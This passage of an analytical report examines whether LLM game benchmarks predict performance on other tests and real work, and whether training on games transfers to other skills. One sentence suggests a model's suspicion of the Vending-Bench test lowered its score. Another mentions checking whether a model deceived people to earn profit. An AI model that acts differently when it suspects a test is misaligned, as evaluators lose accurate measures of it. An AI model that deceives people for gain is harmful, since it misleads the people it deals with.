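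A better control would combine many tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills into one score, like the general-ability number that Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated. If the game ranking still predicted results in new games after controlling for that score, a distinct ability would be a more convincing explanation.

### Which other tests resemble which games

*LMGAME-BENCH* looked for the skills that each game shares with established tests. The researchers compared the game scores of eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their scores on 20 benchmarks. They left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

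Models' rankings on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated strongly with their rankings on mathematics and coding tests. Results on Tetris and 2048 were closer to those on tests of pattern recognition, such as the New York Times puzzle Connections, and Candy Crush results were related to coding results. Results on the courtroom game Ace Attorney correlated strongly with those on a language test. These pairings are plausible, but small samples can easily produce such patterns by chance.

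The uncertainty in a correlation r over n models can be estimated in three steps:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3).
3. Convert both ends back to correlations.

For r = 0.5 and n = 10, z is 0.55 and its 95 per cent range is −0.19 to 1.29. Converted back to a correlation, the range is −0.19 to 0.86, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight negative relationship to a very strong positive one. The range is wider with eight models. *LMGAME-BENCH* also compares five games with 20 tests, giving 100 correlations. Even if every game were unrelated to every test, about five of the correlations would be at least 0.74 in size, positive or negative.

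General ability could also explain a correlation between Sokoban and mathematics. Of these eight models, only the five that reason at length before answering scored above zero in Sokoban with the harness. Reasoning models may be better at both tasks even if the two don't share a particular skill.

The researchers next looked for underlying abilities. They used a method called low-rank matrix factorisation, which describes each model by its amounts of a few hidden abilities and each test by how much it draws on them. They interpreted the four abilities it found as follows:

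| Ability | Games that draw on it most |
|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | Ace Attorney |
| Coding | Candy Crush |
| Symbols and puzzles | Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush |
| Physical reasoning | Sokoban |

The method doesn't give a unique answer, because different sets of abilities can fit the same scores equally well, just as a map can describe the same places using north and east or two diagonal directions. The researchers acknowledge this, and they named the abilities by interpreting which tests went together. Four abilities are also a lot to extract from the scores of eight models.

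A third analysis predicted each game's ranking from scores in five areas: language, physics, visual understanding, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for Sokoban and between 0.82 and 0.87 for Tetris, Ace Attorney and Candy Crush, but only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros. and 0.25 for 2048.

Even the good fits are weaker evidence than they look. With eight models and five predictors, an ordinary regression on unrelated scores would produce a correlation of about 0.83 on average, and one of 0.93 or more about three times in ten. The published weights are all zero or positive, which suggests that the researchers ruled out negative weights. That restriction would make such high correlations by chance less common. But the researchers tested the formula on the same models they fitted it to, so the results don't show how well the five areas would predict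 the ranking of a ninth model. They also describe 2048 as driven mainly by mathematics and coding, although its coding weight is zero and the formula barely predicts how models rank on it.

### Pokémon and 49 standard benchmarks

Karten and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about Pokémon battles. They took a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos later enlarged, and added battle scores for the 16 models that had them. The battle score, called GXE, is the expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

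No benchmark had a rank correlation above 0.77 with the battle scores, and the average size of the correlations was 0.45. The two numbers that explained 91 per cent of the variation in the standard benchmark scores explained only 27 per cent of the variation in battle scores. Several models that did very well on the benchmarks did badly in battles, and some did the reverse. The researchers conclude that Pokémon battling is "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to standard benchmarks.

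An average correlation of 0.45 is too high for that description. If the battle scores were unrelated to the benchmarks, correlations across 16 models would still average about 0.2 in size by chance, which is about half the observed average. But the estimate is very uncertain, since a single correlation of 0.45 across 16 models has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.77.

Each correlation may include fewer than 16 models, because companies choose which scores to publish. Only 23.3 per cent of the cells in the later table have a score, rising to 47.6 per cent in a stricter version with 53 models and 53 benchmarks. At the higher rate, about eight of the 16 models would have a score on a typical benchmark, and the range for a correlation of 0.45 would widen to −0.37 to 0.88. Karten and colleagues don't report how they treated missing scores or how many models each correlation includes.

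The comparison between 91 and 27 per cent is also uneven, because the researchers chose the two summary numbers to explain the standard benchmarks as well as possible, without using the battle scores. A fairer comparison would leave out one standard benchmark at a time, recalculate the two numbers from the rest, and measure how much of the omitted benchmark they explain. Pokémon would be unusual only if the summary numbers explained much less of its battle scores than of most omitted benchmarks.

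If the relationship really is weak, there are at least three possible reasons.

The researchers' explanation is that Pokémon battles test a distinct ability. A battle involves hidden information, an opponent who responds, and mistakes that carry over to later turns. Most standard benchmarks consist of independent questions, so a model could be good at those and bad at battles. The tendency of some models to "panic" after a small mistake fits this explanation.

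A model's scores on mathematics and Pokémon could disagree even if both tasks require the same abilities, because the company may have let it reason at length on mathematics while it chose Pokémon moves almost instantly. Published token counts for 14 models suggest that they reasoned for very different lengths of time in the game. Qwen3.5 Plus wrote an average of 8 tokens per turn, barely enough to name a move, while MiniMax M2.5 wrote 6,218. The counts may leave out hidden reasoning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with an average of only 54.

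Scores also depend on the harness, which raised the very small Gemma3-1B from 29 to 53 per cent. That is more than half the distance to the 71 per cent that Gemini 3 Flash reached without a harness. If a harness helps weak models more than strong ones, it will hide some of the differences between them that appear on other benchmarks.

Dividing each model's total cost by its cost per game suggests that the number of games ranged from about 11 for MiniMax M2.5 to 216 for Claude Opus 4.6. A win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points after 11 games and 7 points after 216. If the battle scores come from these games, some of the scores are very unreliable.

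Unreliable scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. A score's *reliability* is the share of its variation that would reappear in a repeat of the test, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, the observed correlation will be about 0.54. An evaluator could estimate the reliability of the battle scores by splitting each model's games into two halves and comparing the rankings. Repeating the battles with equal reasoning limits would show how much of the disagreement comes from unequal limits. Until someone runs both checks, the Pokémon result is a reason to doubt that standard tests can replace games, but it does not establish that battles measure a separate ability.

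The card-game and Pokémon findings can both be true, because model rankings can carry over from one game to another even if neither game's rankings closely match those on mathematics or coding tests.

### From benchmark scores to real work

Predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others often works well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and other models' results. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the published score. Changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points, so these predictions are accurate enough to show roughly where a model stands.

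The predictions are less useful for choosing between leading models. They put 92.1 per cent of pairs of models in the right order when the researchers ignored differences of less than five points. But leading models are often within five points of each other, which is when a buyer most needs help.

A forecast also has to work for models released after the formula was fitted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models, using only data from before each one's release and five of its own scores, and the typical error rose only slightly, to 4.83 points. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* examines a related problem, predicting a model's score on the rest of a benchmark from its answers to a few questions. All 11 methods it tested relied on similarity between models, and they did markedly worse for models stronger than those they had learned from.

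These results don't show whether game scores would predict how well the next generation of models performs at work. The two studies used different methods, and neither used games to predict job performance.

Agents' results are also hard to predict because they depend on the harness as well as the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* compared 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks. When the harness changed, predictions of exact scores got worse, but predictions of the agents' ranking remained stable. Game tests may therefore be safer for predicting which agent will do better than for predicting how many tasks an agent will complete. But the study predicted rankings from a selection of tasks in the same benchmark, which is easier than predicting them from a game. *EvalBuilder* (2026) warns that cheap tests from other fields may fail to predict an agent's performance when the new task needs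 abilities those tests hardly cover.

Shadarevian and colleagues leave agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job, to future work, so their strong correlations are not evidence about such tasks.

Leaderboards that happen to include the same models offer a rough comparison. Three of the top six models on Game Arena also wrote StarCraft programs for StarSkirmish, which is at least partly a software task:

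| Model | Order on Game Arena | Order on StarSkirmish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 2 |

The rank correlation is −0.5, but it means almost nothing with only three models. Three models can finish in six orders, so even perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in six. With five models, the two rankings would have to be identical or differ by one swap of neighbours for their agreement to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only five of the 120 possible orders are that close to a given ranking, so this would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Argon's StarSkirmish results also varied so much between runs that its rank could easily change.

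Results from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, also show the risk of relying on a single pair of models. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 43 points above GPT-6 Astra on Game Arena but finished far below it on Vending-Bench, where Fable's suspicion of the test may have lowered its result. An evaluator who looked only at this pair might conclude that game rankings are a poor guide for buyers, but a different pair could suggest the opposite.

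### A direct test

A study of whether games forecast work should compare two predictions for every model, one based on general ability alone and one that also uses game scores. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose enough models.** Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 per cent power takes about 29 models, and detecting a small contribution beyond general ability takes many more. Most of them should be close enough in strength that someone might really choose between them. Several versions of one model count for less than the same number of unrelated models, because their results tend to rise and fall together.
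2. **Measure the work directly.** For software, this could be the share of changes that a project's maintainers accept, or the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR uses, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. For business, it could be profit over several months, with a check on whether the model deceived anyone to earn it.
3. **Keep the set-up the same.** Use the same model version and reasoning limit for the games and the work, and try at least two harnesses. A weak correlation is then less likely to come from a change in settings.
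4. **Repeat everything.** Run each game and each job several times to estimate reliability. Without this, an evaluator can't tell a weak relationship from a noisy measurement.
5. **Fix both predictions before scoring the work.** Build the measure of general ability from many tests that aren't games, and publish the two formulas in advance.
6. **Test on new models.** Fit the formulas to older models, then predict the results of later ones, including models from companies that the formulas have never seen.

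Game scores add information if they make predictions for new models more accurate. For example, suppose that predicting the share of accepted software changes from general ability alone gives an average error of 8 percentage points. If adding game scores reduces the error to 6 points, the games may be worth their cost. If the error stays at 8, a buyer can skip them, even if game and software scores are highly correlated.

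The evaluator should also report results separately for each kind of game and each kind of work. Bargaining scores might help predict success in purchasing but not in programming, and an average over both would hide this. With several games and jobs, though, scores on some game-job pairs will correlate by chance, so any promising pair needs a second test on models that weren't used to find it.

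## Whether training on games improves other abilities

A model's game score can predict how well it does at other work even if playing the game teaches it nothing useful. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, for example, Sokoban rankings correlated with mathematics and coding rankings, but training a model on Sokoban did not raise its mathematics or coding scores. *Transfer* is improvement on one task caused by training on another, so only a training experiment can show it directly.

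### How a model learns by playing

In reinforcement learning, a model plays many games, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it wrote in the games that went well. In self-play, the same model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then subtracted the average score for playing first or second in that game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, for example, a win counts as +0.6, a draw as −0.4 and a loss as −1.4. The adjusted score applies to the reasoning trace as well as the move, so a model might learn ways of reasoning that help in other tasks.

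### Sokoban and Tetris

The *LMGAME-BENCH* experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. One copy was trained further on Sokoban with a single box on a 6 × 6 grid, and another on Tetris with a 4 × 4 board. The table shows the percentage of tasks each copy completed.

| Test | Untrained | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
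| Sokoban, 8 × 8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a list of numbers | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

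Transfer between two games may be stronger in one direction than the other. Training on Sokoban added 8.6 points in the simpler version of Tetris, while training on Tetris added 2.0 in the smaller version of Sokoban. Each score is based on 256 test games, so the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

The shopping gain, which looks like the most practical one, depends heavily on the answer format. In these tests, the model had to put its reasoning between special tags. With the tags, the untrained model scored 7.0 and the copy trained on Sokoban scored 19.1. Without them, the scores were 37.9 and 41.8. The advantage from training therefore shrinks from 12 points to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Sokoban practice seems mainly to have reduced the model's trouble with the tags.

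The Blocksworld gains are more convincing, since the model still improved by more than 10 points on the list and grid versions without the tags. But all three versions use the same three-block puzzles, and with the tags the model did not improve on the version written in words. Some of what it learned may have been how to read positions laid out in symbols, as they are in Sokoban.

As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model only on school mathematics. It improved at mathematics but gained little or nothing in Sokoban, Tetris and Blocksworld, so not just any reinforcement learning would have produced the game-trained model's gains. But the mathematics prompts did not use the tags, so this control doesn't rule out practice with the format as an explanation for those gains.

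### Simple games and mathematics

Liu and colleagues did find gains in mathematics. They trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, the three-card game analysed earlier. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores on eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

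| Starting model | Untrained | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three models gained 8 to 10.5 points. They are base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The Llama model, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had also learned to reason at length, gained 1.4. Self-play may therefore have given the base models much of what ordinary later training would have.

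The game results support the same conclusion. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an untrained base model won 0.2 per cent of games of Pig Dice. After training on any one of the three games, none of which uses dice, it won about 98 per cent, the same as an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Such a large jump probably comes from learning to give valid moves. The untrained model also did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker.

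But learning the format is unlikely to explain the whole gain on the eight tests. On the science and general knowledge tests, the prompts for the untrained Qwen models included worked examples, which demonstrate the format, while the prompts for the trained models had none. The smaller Qwen model still gained about 10 points on these two tests, as much as on the other six. The larger model gained 6 points on these two and 11 on the other six.

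Training on Kuhn poker alone produced 9.4 of the smaller model's 10.5-point gain. Each player in that game can face only six situations, so there is very little strategy to learn, and whatever helped with mathematics must have been more general. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits such as working through cases one by one helped. GPT-4.1 found this habit in 72 per cent of games late in training and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. The similar rates are suggestive, but they don't show that the habit came from the games or raised the scores.

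The researchers also varied the opponent. Training against a fixed model helped less than self-play, and training against random moves did not improve the model, so practice with the format is not enough by itself. But a random opponent does not make the rewards random, because good moves still win more often. A stricter control would decide by coin toss whether each game counted as a win. This would test whether rewards unrelated to good play can still strengthen useful habits that a base model already has, a possibility that Liu and colleagues note.

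### Games compared with mathematics and code

In *GlyphBench* (September 2026), Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They used the same learning method to train one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games shown as grids of text symbols, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a computer generates and checks.

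| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games improved scores by 7.4 points and training on mathematics improved them by 6.3, so most of the gain doesn't require games. The 95 per cent range for the difference is 0.4 to 2.0 points, but it accounts only for chance in which test problems were used. Each kind of training was run only once, so a repeat could reverse the order.

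The researchers also varied how much text a model could write. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the game-trained model scored 53.3 per cent, close to the untrained model's 54.2 per cent with twice the limit. Some of the benefit may therefore come from finishing sooner. At 32,000 tokens the game-trained model was still 7.4 points ahead, so hitting the token limit probably doesn't explain all of the benefit.

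Game training had no clear effect on competition mathematics (78.6 per cent before and 78.4 after). On two software-repair tests, one score fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent and the other rose from 8.0 to 8.9, but neither change was statistically significant.

The mathematics results conflict less than they seem. SPIRAL's large gains came from base models, whereas Qwen3.5-4B was already good at competition mathematics, and the model trained on Sokoban already solved nine in ten school problems. *Stratagem* (2026) does report substantial gains in competition mathematics from self-play that gives extra weight to games in which the model reasoned abstractly. It argues that rewarding only wins can't separate general reasoning from tricks that work in only one game.

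### Transfer from one strategic game to another

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tried to directly teach Qwen3-4B to reason about other players. On each turn, the model wrote down what it thought the other player had intended and expected it to do, along with its own intention and its prediction of the other player's next move. The training rewarded good results in the game and guesses that matched what the other player wrote and did.

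The researchers then tested each trained model on a harder game of the same type. Higher scores below are better, and scores are averaged over both seats where the seats differ.

| Training game | Test game | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | 60.6 | 72.6 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | 58.8 | 68.4 |
| Small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game | Larger version of Hanabi | 55.5 | 68.6 |

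When He and colleagues kept the written structure but removed the reward for accurate guesses, the model played the smaller version of Hanabi no better than the baseline. Practice with the structure alone was therefore not enough to improve play in that game, although this control covered only a game used in training.

A 4-billion-parameter SPIRAL model scored 63.7 at Kuhn poker, below the 70.4 of Qwen3-4B without game training. The SPIRAL model had probably started from the weaker base version, so this isn't a failed replication. But it suggests that self-play on a game can leave a model worse at that game than ordinary training would.

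Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained models on two conversation games in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one, a speaker names features of an object until a listener can identify it. In the other, an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, while the defender tries to guess it first. The models first imitated dialogues from stronger models, then learned from self-play using foresight optimisation, which estimates how a change in one player will affect what the other learns next.

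The tests were seven games for several players. These are the average scores:

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Imitation of Twenty Questions | 55.2 | 55.1 |
| Imitation of a city-guessing game | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| Imitation of the two strategic games | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Imitation, then standard reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Imitation, then foresight optimisation | 60.1 | 64.3 |

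The paper reports an average of 51.5 for the untrained Qwen model, but the model's seven scores average 57.7. The gain from training is therefore 6.6 points, about half of what the reported average implies.

The two guessing games are a useful control because they involve questions and deductions but little need to anticipate an opponent. Training on them lowered Qwen's average, so practice at conversation games in general doesn't explain its improvement. Imitation, however, accounts for about half of Qwen's gain and two-thirds of Llama's. Nearly half of Llama's average gain came from a game about sharing a restaurant bill, where its score rose from 70 to 98, while its auction score fell from 29 to 13.

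### Ruling out other explanations

A model can improve after playing games without having learned to plan. There are four other possible explanations, and testing each requires a different control. These experiments tested some of them better than others.

| Other explanation | Control that would test it | Closest control used |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra training would help | Train for as long on tasks that aren't games | Mathematics and code in Creus Castanyer and colleagues; mathematics in *LMGAME-BENCH* |
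| The model learned the answer format | Train on the same games with random rewards, and test in several formats | Random opponents in Liu and colleagues; tests without tags in *LMGAME-BENCH* |
| The model reasons for longer | Report the length of answers, and compare models under equal limits | Four text limits in Creus Castanyer and colleagues |
| The model already had the ability | Give the untrained model many attempts | An instruction-tuned model in Liu and colleagues, for games only |

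The last explanation is hard to rule out from average scores. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time before training has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, the model has become far more reliable at something it could already do. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers still disagreed in October 2026 about whether reinforcement learning can also extend what a model can do.

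### What this says about frontier models

The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and frontier models have already had far more training in reasoning. The closest comparison to a frontier model is the DeepSeek model in SPIRAL, which gained only 1.4 points, a reason to expect little improvement from training a frontier model on tic-tac-toe.

A model also stops learning from a very simple game once it has mastered it. If every game of tic-tac-toe ends in a draw, each result equals the average, so the training program has nothing to reinforce. Longer games leave more to learn. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' evaluation, for example, GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4 per cent of the maximum reward in a single attempt at the survival game Craftax. To find out whether practice at such games improves a frontier model's other abilities, a developer would have to train several copies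 on games and several on other tasks, using the same amount of computing power.

### Good training games and good test games

A game can be useful for training but useless as a test. Training on Kuhn poker improved a small base model's mathematics, but the game is too easy to be used to rank the best models of 2026, which already break even against perfect play in larger card games. Conversely, Sokoban scores can distinguish models that are good at mathematics from those that aren't, even if training on Sokoban doesn't improve a model's mathematics.

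If training on a game improved a model's performance on other tasks, that would show that the game exercises something useful for those tasks, at least for that model. It would not show that game rankings predict results on other tasks. For example, if the same training raised every model's software score by five points, the models' software ranking would stay the same and could still be unrelated to their game ranking.

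Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, propose choosing games with both purposes in mind. Their games score a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Each game should be closely related to others, so that skills learned on one can help with another. They would exclude tasks such as reversing a cryptographic code, because a solution would not help with anything else.

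Training on a game can also spoil it as a test. Training on Sokoban more than doubled a model's score on the small boards, but its database score fell. Someone using Sokoban to forecast coding ability would have expected the database score to rise. Evaluators therefore need to know which games a developer has trained on, or use new games.
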